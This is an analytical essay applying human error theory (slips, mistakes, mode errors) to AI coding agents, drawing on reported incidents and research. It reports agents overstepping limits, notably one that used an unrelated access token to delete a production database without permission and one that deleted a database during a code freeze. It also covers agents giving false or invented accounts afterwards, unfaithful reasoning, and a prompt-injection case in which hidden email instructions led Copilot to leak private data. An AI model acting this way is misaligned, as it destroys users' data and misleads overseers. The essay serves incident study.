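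For each task, Lee defined the usual tools as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. The measure of how closely a run kept to them was:

adherence = number of usual tools the run used ÷ number of tools in either the run or the usual set

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The gap was too small to detect in the first half of the runs and grew towards the end. Runs that left the usual path also tended to stay off it. After one call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to an unusual tool too.

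Lee concludes that drifting off the usual path causes failure, but failure could also cause the drift. An agent that never finds the right document has no reason to call the tool that sends it, so a failed run may lack a usual tool call because it has already failed. A gap that appears late fits this explanation too. Lee also estimates that restarting the runs that had strayed furthest at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent, but nobody has yet tested this by restarting runs.

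Even if Lee is right about the cause, the finding is compatible with capture. Lee's usual path is the one that works for a particular task, whereas a habit is the path a model has followed most often across many tasks. The two differ when a task requires something unusual. James's diner got into bed out of habit, and so left the usual path for dressing for dinner. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether the unusual tools in failed runs are the ones the same model favours elsewhere.

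### Agents that follow a changed priority

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) provides stronger evidence against habit. It tested agents on customer-service and office tasks in which two pieces of information, A and B, were useful and the agent could look up either one first. Some runs included a plan that put A first, others an almost identical plan that put B first, and others no plan.

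In the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first 84.9 per cent of the time without a plan, 90.9 per cent with the plan for A, and 0.3 per cent with the plan for B. The "default trap" in the paper's title is to conclude that an agent ignores its plan when the plan agrees with what the agent does by default, as the first two figures alone might suggest. Across three kinds of task and two models, switching the plan changed the share of runs that began with A by 67 to 99 percentage points.

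When Li and colleagues reversed the order in which customer records appeared, the share of runs that began with A fell by 63 to 98 points. The influence of the plan remained between 97 and 100 points in either order. A default that depends so much on the order of a list is probably not a deep habit from training, so an instruction should override it more easily than it would override the robots' tendency to grasp a nearby object.

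The test also favoured the instruction because the plan stayed in view throughout and stated the priority directly, and the measured choice came within ten responses. It is harder for an agent to apply an exception that it read 200 steps earlier and must recognise as relevant when the moment comes. Even under these favourable conditions, the agent in one hotel search asked for prices first whatever the plan told it to prioritise. Still, the results show that a software agent's usual choice does not generally override a clear instruction.

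### When following a routine helps

A routine helps when its steps follow the order the task requires, as when an agent looks around a new room or reads a file before editing it. Working out such steps afresh takes time and creates more chances for error. But the routine can cause errors when one detail changes the right action and most of the familiar cues stay the same. The robots are an extreme case because their demonstrations contained hardly any examples of turning away.

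The cost of an error matters as much as its probability. It is worth checking the situation before a routine step if:

probability that the routine is wrong × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a routine is wrong 2 per cent of the time and checking takes one extra step. If the agent opens the wrong drawer and needs three steps to put it right, the expected loss is 0.06 steps, and checking is not worthwhile. If the agent wrongly deletes a database that would take 1,000 steps to rebuild, the expected loss is 20 steps, and it should check every time.

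The probability in this calculation must be for the present situation, because an average over past runs can be badly misleading. A gripper near a bowl may have grasped it in almost every demonstration, but if the instruction has changed to the stove, grasping the bowl is almost certainly wrong. AutoTool's 30 per cent limit reduces the number of unchecked actions but doesn't account for the damage each could do. A limit based on potential damage would let the agent look around without restriction but stop it before it deleted anything out of habit.

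## The right action on the wrong object or in the wrong setting

An agent can delete the wrong thing even when no habit takes over. It may have a good reason to delete something and carry out the deletion properly, but name the wrong target or misjudge which system it is working in. Norman calls the first mistake a description error, in which the person specifies the act too loosely, and the second a mode error, in which the person specifies it properly but for a situation they have misread. He groups them because both arise while the person is forming the intention, before any schemas compete for control.

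In four incidents from 2025 and 2026, agents reportedly destroyed files or databases. Most of these errors seem to be mistakes rather than slips, because the agent apparently held a false belief about how something worked, although all four look like the right action on the wrong object or in the wrong setting.

### Incomplete descriptions

Norman explains description errors with an idea about memory that he and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow published in 1979. They proposed that people start from a description of something to find it in memory. The description needs only enough detail to separate the right item from the others that might be meant at the time.

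This explains why the sugar-bowl lid ended up on the coffee cup. A loose description of the bowl works every day until a cup with the same opening stands nearby. The same description then fails because the surroundings have changed.

In one slip Norman collected, a cook who meant to measure out rice poured cooking oil into the measuring cup, because both were in glass containers on the counter. In another, someone threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. So the two objects can be in different rooms, as long as they share the features in the description.

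Software agents identify most objects by text, such as a file name or a database address, and another program determines which object the text refers to. That program can select a different object from the one the agent meant. Norman's cook didn't face this risk, because a person looks for an object that fits the description and selects it directly.

### The folder named "~"

On macOS and Linux, a program called the shell interprets typed commands. It treats a tilde ("~") as shorthand for the user's home directory, the folder that holds their personal files. A file or folder can also be named "~", and a command can refer to it by putting the tilde in quotation marks. *SC2088*, a help page for ShellCheck, a tool that finds faults in shell commands, says that a quoted tilde does not expand to the home directory.

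| Text in the command | What the shell takes it to mean |
|---|---|
| `~` | The user's home directory |
| `"~"` | An item named "~" in the current folder |
| `./~` | The same item, because `./` means "in the current folder" |

Docker, a company that sells isolated environments for running agents, describes an incident that a user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reported on 28 November 2025:

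1. The agent created a folder named "~" by mistake.
2. Later it tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.
3. The shell replaced the tilde with the location of the home directory, and the command deleted the user's own files.

The quotation-mark rule may also explain the first step. A command to create `"~/notes"`, with the quotation marks, makes a folder named "~" inside the current one. If so, the agent wrongly added quotation marks when creating the folder, then omitted them from a later command that needed them.

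Only the shell's behaviour is firmly established. The rest comes from the user's report, and retellings differ in detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports, includes the case but gives a slightly different command. Neither the study nor Docker quotes any reasoning the agent wrote before it ran the command.

The deletion is best classified as a description error. The agent was right to remove the stray folder and chose a suitable command, but the name it wrote, "~", also fitted the far more valuable home directory. The main alternative is a capture error, since people and agents usually delete a folder by typing its bare name, which works for nearly every folder but not for one named "~". The agent may also have had a wrong belief about tildes. Researchers could easily test this by asking the same model, in a fresh session,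 what `rm -rf ~` does. If it reliably answers correctly, ignorance is a poor explanation.

Capture and description error would be harder to separate. One test would vary the commands the agent runs just before the critical one. If capture causes the error, it should be more common after a long series of deletions without quotation marks than after a series with them. There would be no reason to expect this difference if an ambiguous name were the only cause.

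People sometimes confuse this case with a better-known one from December 2025. A user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets were sensible, but the fourth was the home directory. Docker suggests that the agent may have interpreted the request as including the home directory, or may have copied a pattern from its training data. The first explanation would make the error a mistake, and the second would make it something like capture. The project could also have contained a folder named "~", as in the November case, but nobody has reported one.

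The most widely circulated explanation is inconclusive. Willison (2025) quotes Claude telling the user that Claude Code "accidentally included" the home directory. Claude was reading a log after the event, so "accidentally" is an interpretation of the command, not a record of what the agent intended. The same caution applies to a more recent incident with Claude Opus 5. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent blamed a typo, which would be a slip, but also took the home directory for a temporary backup, which would be a false belief.

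### Windows folders that led somewhere else

A junction in Windows is a link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another folder. Opening the junction shows the files in that other folder. The junction holds no copies, so deleting those files deletes the originals.

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Two news reports together give most of the sequence, Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026):

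1. The developer was repairing software for analysing historical data on stock options. He told the agent to work on copies of the files and leave the originals alone.
2. The first ten of 11 repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs.
3. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy.
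4. The mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the live project. The script followed them and deleted the files it found there.
5. After the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332, about 13 per cent, belonged to the old mirror it was meant to delete. The script also damaged the records of Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project. According to InternetUA, Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents. The developer admitted that he had no up-to-date copy on another server.

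How junctions work is well documented, but everything about this loss comes from one Reddit post, which is no longer online. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed its scale, and the headline of TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* includes the word "allegedly". The news reports all repeat the same account, so having several of them adds little evidence.

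This was more likely a mistake than another description error. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent did not recognise the junctions as links and treated them as actual folders. If so, it wrote the script it meant to write, and the script ran as planned, but the plan rested on a false belief about what the mirror contained. The case resembles a description error because "everything under the mirror folder" covered both the old copy and the live files that the junctions led to, just as one description covered both the cup and the bowl. But to make a description error, the agent would have had to know about the links and then specify its target too loosely. That reading would be more plausible if a log showed that the agent had read about the junctions earlier in the session.

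An older report offers some support for classifying the error as a mistake rather than a slip. Zhong and colleagues list a case in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing working copies of a project and deleted the user's Windows profile folders. An agent that lacks the rule "check for links before deleting a folder" should make the same error whenever the situation arises, whereas a slip should happen only some of the time. But two reports can't show how often agents handle junctions correctly.

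The agent could have noticed the difference in a standard Windows folder listing, which labels a junction `<JUNCTION>` and an ordinary folder `<DIR>`. A file count would also have looked wrong, because the script reached more than seven times as many files as the mirror itself held.

### Mode errors in editors and cockpits

Norman took the name "mode error" from early text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, someone trying to insert the word "edit" typed it correctly but didn't realize the system was in command mode. The keystrokes destroyed the whole manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage.

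Such errors also happen away from computers. In one slip that Norman collected, a man who had been dictating into a hand-held microphone for an hour left the room to ask a question. When he came back, he picked up the telephone handset to continue dictating. Norman thinks a loose description contributed here too, since a handset and a microphone are both things to hold and talk into.

By Reason's three questions, the typist's error is a mistake because the actions went as planned but the plan failed. Norman counts it as a slip because the action was appropriate for one of the editor's modes. A practical way to separate mode errors from mistakes is to ask what would have prevented the error. The typist knew what both modes did and needed only to glance at the screen. Someone who deletes a manuscript because they believe the editor keeps a backup needs to learn how the editor works.

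Automation has made aircraft modes harder to follow. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, pointed out that an older device usually changes mode only when its user tells it to. An automated aircraft can also change mode by itself, for example when it reaches an altitude the crew set earlier. Pilots then have to keep track of changes they did not make. They can make a mode error without touching the controls, by failing to intervene when the aircraft starts doing something they don't expect.

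The difference between modes can be small. On the Airbus A320, pilots used the same knob to set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. In angle mode, "3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute on a normal approach, while in vertical-speed mode "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. An A320 crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992 after descending at about the higher rate, and investigators considered confusion between the two modes a likely explanation.

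### An agent in the wrong folder

A coding agent's commands similarly depend on the current folder, which can change. The command `rm -rf *` deletes nearly everything in the shell's current folder, so a routine cleanup can be disastrous if the shell is in the wrong place. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which a user interrupted Claude Code and its shell lost track of the current folder. The agent then ran the command in the project's top folder instead of the folder of build files it was meant to empty.

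This is the clearest mode error among the agent cases. The command suited the folder the agent was supposed to be in, but the folder had changed without any action by the agent. Sarter and Woods found the same kind of change in cockpits. Another explanation is that the harness was at fault. If nothing in the context window showed that the folder had changed, the agent had no more reason to suspect it than a pilot whose display is frozen. A command that prints the current folder would have revealed the change.

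Another report on the same list describes Claude Code creating files called "nul" on Windows, which users then struggled to delete, because it discarded unwanted output the way Unix systems such as macOS and Linux do. People in Norman's collection made a similar mistake when they typed an editor's end-of-text symbol on systems that did not use it. The agent's mistake could be a mode error, in which it acts as if it were on a Unix system. It could also be capture, if the Unix form is much more common in the training data and displaces the Windows one even when the agent has correctly identified the system. Researchers could test this by asking the agent which system it is using immediately before the command. If it answered correctly and then used the Unix form anyway, that would point to capture.

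### The PocketOS deletion

Software companies often run two copies of a service, a production copy that customers use and a staging copy for testing changes. The same command can be harmless in staging but cause severe damage in production, much as the same keystroke can have different effects in different modes of an editor.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up. *Cursor + Claude Just Nuked a Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) summarises a timeline posted by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and ran in Cursor, a programming tool. During a routine task it found that two sets of login details didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It had no permission of its own to do so, but it found an access token, which works like a password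 for programs, in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token only for adding web addresses, but the agent used it to send the deletion request. Within nine seconds the database was gone, along with its backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

All of this is Crane's account. In a written confession afterwards, the agent said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. That statement is weaker evidence than the sequence of commands, because a language model asked to explain a disaster can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason influenced its choice.

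If the confession is accurate, the error was most likely a mistake rather than a slip. The agent knew which copy it was working on, but it misunderstood the hosting service and believed that a deletion requested from staging would affect only staging. Unlike a typist who types one word in the wrong mode, it also took several deliberate steps to carry out its plan, including searching for a token that would allow the deletion.

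The mistake could still have been a mode error. If the agent had looked up the volume and confused the production volume's identifier with the staging volume's, it would have been wrong only about the present situation. In either case, the cue is a record of which copies of the service used the volume. That record would correct a confused identifier at once, but it would help with the false belief only if the agent thought it worth checking.

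A second misunderstanding concerned the token, which was meant for a narrow purpose but could evidently be used to delete a database. Anyone who judged it by that purpose, including the person who left it in a file, would have underestimated the damage it could do.

### The shadow database

Three months later, another production database was lost after an agent gave a tool the wrong address. The tool was Prisma, which helps developers to change the structure of a database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article published by Prisma's makers, explains how earlier versions planned such a change:

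1. Prisma connects to a second, disposable database, called the shadow database.
2. It wipes the shadow database without asking for confirmation.
3. It repeats all the project's recorded structural changes, known as migrations, in the empty database.
4. From the result, it works out what the real database should look like.

Prisma usually creates and removes the shadow database itself. Many hosting companies don't allow this, so the developer has to provide a database and give Prisma its address. The documentation warns against using the same address for the shadow database and the real one.

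According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from outdated migrations. Tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July and presents it as the developer's report.

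The agent first wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that the agent was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Prisma's makers confirm that the tool wipes any database it is given as a shadow database, but the account of how the agent came to supply the live address rests on the developer's post.

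In Antipov's article, Prisma, not the agent, treated the live database as disposable, and nothing in the account shows that the agent thought it was connected to a test copy. These details don't support the headline, which describes a mode error in which the agent confused the production environment with a test one.

A description error would fit better, because the option called for a database address and the live database's address matches that description. The similar names make the confusion easier. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026), a user reports the same loss from a command that set `--shadow-database-url` to `$DATABASE_URL`, a common name for the address of a project's main database.

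But a description error also requires a correct object that the description failed to distinguish from the wrong one. The person with the lid had a sugar bowl on the table. No account of the July incident mentions a spare database that the agent could have meant. It seems more likely that the agent supplied the only database it had and didn't take into account that Prisma would wipe it, which would be a mistake about how the tool works. The command's name makes this mistake easier to make, because a comparison normally reads data without changing it.

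People have made the same substitution. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi), a Railway user describes running the command with the production address and losing every table of a live business. yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reports an identical loss on 22 May but doesn't say whether a person or an agent ran the command. Madden, who is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, argues that such losses are failures of tools, not of agents. The Railway reports support at least part of this argument, because an option that leads both people and agents to wipe live databases is a hazard whatever the reason in each case.

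The agent was about to supply the same address for the shadow database that the website used, and it could have avoided the loss by comparing the two. Checking the shadow address alone might not have been enough, since an address doesn't necessarily show whether the database behind it is live.

### Information outside the context window

In the tests with altered puzzles, the prompt included the detail that changed the answer, and models often registered it before they gave the familiar answer. In most of the incidents here, the agent may never have received the deciding detail. To get it, the agent would have had to list a folder, check which folder it was in or look up what used the volume, and it had no particular reason to suspect that it needed to. The folder named "~" is an exception, because the agent had already seen the name and only needed to apply a rule about quotation marks.

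Repeating an instruction more firmly might help against a habit, but the agent in the junction case would still not have known which files were the originals. The developer had already told it to leave those files alone. The agent could have been trying to follow that instruction and still deleted them, because the script reached them through the mirror's folder names.

Missing information also delays the discovery of an error. One person in Norman's collection poured orange juice into a coffee cup instead of a glass, drank it, and noticed only when they went back to pour some coffee. The agent in the junction case had no such clue while its script was running. If a script produces no error message, deleting 55,550 files looks the same to the agent as deleting 7,332 until something reports the total.

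## Whether an agent can fail to do what it intended

The deletions were hard to classify partly because nobody knew what the agents intended. We can ask a person what they intended, but for an agent we first have to decide what counts as an intention. It could be the user's instruction, the plan the agent writes before it acts, or a representation of the task inside the model.

### What a slip requires of a person

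The philosopher Santiago Amaya defines a slip as an action contrary to a governing intention, an account first published in 2013 and developed in *The Argument from Slips* (2015). For example, someone who has just moved house sets off for home and drives to the old address. The intention to get home prompts the whole trip, but the driver follows the old route out of habit. The driver knows the new address, has made no error of judgement and still wants to get there. Noticing the error is usually enough to correct it, and people who notice don't defend what they did.

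Amaya's *Out of Habit* applies this to a killing. On 1 January 2009, the police officer Johannes Mehserle was arresting Oscar Grant at a station in Oakland. He warned Grant that he would use his taser, then drew his gun and shot him dead. Amaya treats the shooting as a slip, because Mehserle had practised drawing the gun for many hours and the taser for only a few, though the prosecution argued that he meant to shoot. Amaya contrasts the case with two errors that were not slips. An officer in Chicago made an error of judgement, using a taser on a man who wrongly appeared to be attacking. An officer in Honolulu showed a lack of restraint when he lost his temper and used a taser for 30 seconds, though the limit was five.

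Amaya's definition of a slip is narrower than Norman's, since it requires that the intention prompt the wrong action. Forgetting to stop at the bank would not count.

### Three candidates for an agent's intention

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a project but keep the folder `archive`. The agent writes a plan to delete `build`, `temp` and `archive`, then deletes all three. The class of this error depends on what we take the intention to be:

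| What counts as the intention | How the deletion relates to it | Class of error |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | The deletion departs from it | Slip |
| The agent's written plan | The deletion follows it, but the plan was wrong | Mistake |
| The model's internal representation of the task | Depends on whether the model still represented "keep `archive`" as its goal when it wrote the command | Slip if it did, lapse or mistake if it did not |

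The instruction is the easiest of these to check, but it records what the user wanted. Treating it as the agent's intention would mean classifying misunderstandings and refusals as slips.

The written plan is a better candidate for the agent's intention. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that store their beliefs, desires and plans in files as ordinary language, and use a language model to work out what to do next. Such a plan exists before the action and can guide it, as a person's intention does. But a model can write a plan that has little influence on its actions.

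Researchers have found internal states that behave somewhat like intentions. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They looked for a state with three properties drawn from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning: it forms before the action, it allows the action to take different forms, and it lasts until the action is finished.

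Researchers found a representation of a model's next task in the output of 122 of its attention heads, which fetch information from earlier text. Three tokens before the model began a task, they could turn this output into a correct description of the task more than 90 per cent of the time. When they copied the output from a program in one language into a program in another, the model usually began the same task in the new language.

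The model appears to reread the task description as it writes and compare it with the code so far to work out what remains, rather than carry this state forward. When Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 attention heads read from the description, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 per cent of the time. If agents work the same way, they lose the goal when the instruction leaves the context window, unless a summary preserves it.

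Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the state they found counts as a goal on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require a single state to persist throughout. The state represents what the model is about to do, so it will normally match the action, whereas a slip requires a goal that remains while the agent does something else. The robot in *DERAIL* comes closer to a slip, because its language part still distinguished the instructions while the arm followed the habit.

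*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) suggests that a model can compare what it meant to write with what appeared. The researchers gave models open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." Chat-trained models largely settled on a topic before writing the first word. The researchers then asked one of them, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In all eight subjects they tried, they could make the model disown an answer it had written freely by replacing its internal record of the request with one for a different topic. This resembles the monitor that Norman inferred from people who catch their own slips. However, the model made the comparison when asked, and the researchers did not test it in long tasks with tool calls.

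### What an observer could check

Internal states are out of reach in most incidents, but the agent's log can still separate three kinds of failure:

| What happened | Evidence | Closest human error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never understood the instruction | It explains or applies the instruction wrongly from the start | Mistake |
| The instruction dropped out of the context window | The text sent to the model at that step no longer contains it | Lapse |
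| The agent restated the instruction correctly, then acted against it | The restatement and the action both appear in the log, with the instruction still in the window | Slip |

Often the instruction is still in the context window but the agent never mentions it, so an engineer can't tell from the log whether the agent took it into account. The engineer could restore the session to the moment before the error, make two copies, and ask one what the instruction requires. The other should continue without being asked, because the question would remind it of the instruction. If the first copy answers correctly and the second repeats the error, the agent probably didn't misunderstand the instruction.

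An agent that restates an instruction correctly and then takes the wrong action could also be knowingly disobeying. A person who slips still means to follow the instruction, whereas one who disobeys has decided against it. Signs of disobedience in a log would include a reason for departing from the instruction, written before the action, or later steps to hide the departure.

With people, we could also point out the error and see whether they correct it at once, but this works less well for agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that users may reward answers for being agreeable, and that training on such feedback can encourage flattery. An agent may therefore apologise and reverse course whether or not it ever meant to comply. Removing the apparent reason for disobeying and running the task again would be more informative. If the agent then complies, that reason probably contributed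 to the original error.

### Poker players that misapply their own rule

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for the point at which an agent's action parts from its reasoning. Language models played Texas Hold'em against one another in a simulator. Before each action, the agent had to write down its equity, which is its estimated chance of winning, and its pot odds:

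pot odds = amount needed to stay in ÷ (pot + that amount)

It then had to restate a rule, announce a decision and act. The rule was:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds;
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds;
- otherwise call, which means paying to stay in.

This let Wang check separately whether the decision followed from the agent's own numbers and whether the action matched the decision. A program also produced a reference action by estimating the true equity from 500 simulated outcomes and applying a similar rule.

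The agents' actions differed from their announced decisions only 0.7 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An earlier method, which inferred the decision from phrases in the agent's free text, gave a figure of 26 per cent for Haiku. That method often mistook an option the agent had mentioned and rejected for its decision.

The decisions themselves were less reliable. Haiku's choice differed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 usable decisions, and Wang could trace the source of 653 of these errors:

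| Source of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimate of equity | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied the rule it had just stated | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Too close to the threshold to judge | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the agent gave its equity as 0.42 and its pot odds as 0.167. The threshold for raising was therefore 0.217, so the rule required a raise. The agent called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

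Wang describes this as an invalid inference, because the agent stated the premises correctly but drew a conclusion that does not follow from them. In an execution error, the agent would have announced a raise and then called, but here it announced a call and called. The error is a mistake in Reason's sense if the agent intended the decision it announced, but looks more like a slip if it intended to follow the rule.

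Haiku's explanation is evidence against a slip. It gave a reason for not raising, whereas Amaya's driver has none to offer for taking the old road. Haiku's restatement of the rule is only weak evidence that it had adopted the rule, since the prompt supplied the exact wording. It may have treated the rule as advice and followed its own judgment of the hand instead.

Another test fits this reading. Wang told some of the Haiku agents to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. The agents could evidently do the comparison more often than they had, but the new wording also made clear that they were not free to use their judgement.

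In 99.5 per cent of Haiku's misapplications, the rule required a raise and the agent did something more passive. Wang argues that arithmetic errors would have gone in both directions, so this points to a general preference for caution. The preference could be a habit from training, since ordinary poker advice is to be careful with weak hands. But raising is the most aggressive move, so any departure from a required raise has to be more passive. The figure would be more informative with a count of how often the rule required each action.

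Misapplications made up 3.1 per cent of DeepSeek's usable decisions, compared with 11.3 per cent of Haiku's. Most of DeepSeek's traceable errors came from poor estimates or close calls. It gave a complete labelled answer only 62 per cent of the time, but Wang argues that this is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap between a stated rule and a decision therefore varies between language models, and Schmied and colleagues' button-pressing agents, which ignored their own correct reasoning, may not be typical.

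### Whether written reasoning shows what drives the action

All of this assumes that the written reasoning influences the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can affect the answer directly, and the steps may only make that answer look justified. In the poker study, Haiku could have decided to call based on the cards alone. The line stating the rule would then not have affected the decision, so the mistake could not have been a faulty inference from that rule.

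There is good evidence that such shortcuts occur. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it had invented plausible reasoning for an answer it was given.

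Asking for better explanations may not help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test on 100 examples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but the share that the answer depended on hardly changed, going from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent.

The objection is weaker for tasks that a model can't do without writing things down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. An agent combining the results of a dozen tool calls probably depends on its notes more than one classifying a sentence. Researchers could check the poker agents by changing the written equity from 0.42 to 0.10 before the model announces its decision. If the model still calls, the number probably had little influence.

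### What a confession is worth

An agent's explanation after the event is even weaker evidence. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. When the user questioned it, the agent called this a "catastrophic failure on my part" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). Taken literally, this explanation would rule out a slip caused by routine.

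But the agent was wrong even about something the user could check. It told him that a rollback was impossible, and Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the user tried one anyway and recovered the data. Panic is also a common explanation in human writing, so that explanation, like the PocketOS agent's confession, may have had nothing to do with the cause.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a false explanation can arise. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced its answer to be an unrelated word. When they asked whether it had meant to write that word, it usually said it was an accident. They then inserted the internal pattern for the word into the model's processing of the original sentence. The model accepted the word as intended more often, and in the paper's examples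 it made up a reason for choosing it. Inserting the pattern after the forced word had no such effect.

The experiment suggests that the model's answer drew on a record of its earlier state as well as the visible text. This gives some support to the idea that a model can have something like a prior intention. But the model couldn't tell that the record was false, and it invented a reason for choosing the word. An investigator can use an agent's confession to decide what to look for in the log, but shouldn't rely on it to classify the error.

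### Using the categories without assuming a mind

Some researchers doubt that agents have intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. If agents have no intentions, none of their errors would be slips in Amaya's sense.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses its categories of error to generate hypotheses about an incident, and states that they imply no human-like mental state. For example, some models will comply with a harmful request they would normally refuse when it is encoded as a string of letters and digits. An investigator who classifies this as a failure of understanding would predict that other disguises, such as a different language, will also work. The investigator can test that prediction without deciding whether the model understands anything.

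The reply works as long as the categories lead to different tests, as they do for EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives two possible errors: Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Public information isn't enough to tell which occurred. Investigators would need the email, the prompts and the model's written reasoning, which might not accurately reflect how it reached its decision. They could also label the email clearly as untrusted and run the same version of the system again. If Copilot then ignored the commands, that would be evidence that it had originally failed to distinguish them from the user's requests.

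## How well the slip categories predict recorded agent failures

Researchers can test whether the slip categories are useful for agents without settling whether agents have intentions. Theories of human slips make six predictions about where errors should occur and what they should look like. No one has fully tested any of them in software agents, though work on riddles, robots and simple tools is relevant to several.

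| Prediction | Status in agents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong action resembles a more common one | Partly tested | True of most errors on altered riddles; robots completed the habitual task in only a minority of failures |
| Errors rise with the frequency of the routine | Partly tested | Models did worse on altered versions of riddles they knew well; tool-using agents lack a similar measure of habit strength |
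| Errors rise with the similarity between the routine and the intended action | Partly tested | Agents often edit a file whose name resembles the target |
| Errors cluster where two sequences diverge | Partly tested | Robots failed more often the further they had gone towards the usual object |
| Errors rise after an interruption or a loss of context | Untested | Users have reported cases, but without a comparison rate |
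| Greater skill brings fewer mistakes but a larger share of slips | Untested | Studies of larger models measure consistency, not slips |

The prediction about skill follows from how people learn. A beginner often chooses a wrong method, while an expert chooses the right one and carries out most of it by habit. Suppose a beginner makes 20 mistakes and 5 slips in 100 tasks, and an expert makes 2 mistakes and 4 slips. The expert makes fewer errors of both kinds, but slips rise from a fifth of all errors to two-thirds.

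*WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, inspected 400 failed runs and attributed 24.6 per cent of them to editing a file whose name resembled the target's. For example, an agent asked to work on `budget_2024.xlsx` also changed `budget_2023.xlsx`. The paper calls this "distractor capture", but in Norman's terms it is a description error, because nothing suggests that the agent had more practice with the 2023 file. The figure would be better evidence alongside a comparable error rate for folders with no similar file names.

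Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, measured the effect of similarity more directly. Their system turns a task that an agent often repeats into a fixed script, and a guard decides whether each new request fits the script. The guard wrongly let the script run on 2.6 per cent of natural rewordings, but on 26 per cent of requests near the edge of what the script covered. The slip model predicts this pattern, but these errors, like AutoTool's, came from a routine that engineers had added, not from a language model's own habits.

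The evidence on where errors cluster is less clear. Lee found that failed runs strayed only gradually, but sequences diverge at different steps in different tasks, so averaging over many tasks would hide any clusters. A better test would mark the points of divergence in advance and compare error rates there and at other steps. The effect of losing context would be easier to test, since engineers could copy a run halfway through, shorten the history in one copy and count the errors in both.

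### The 290 reports of misused files

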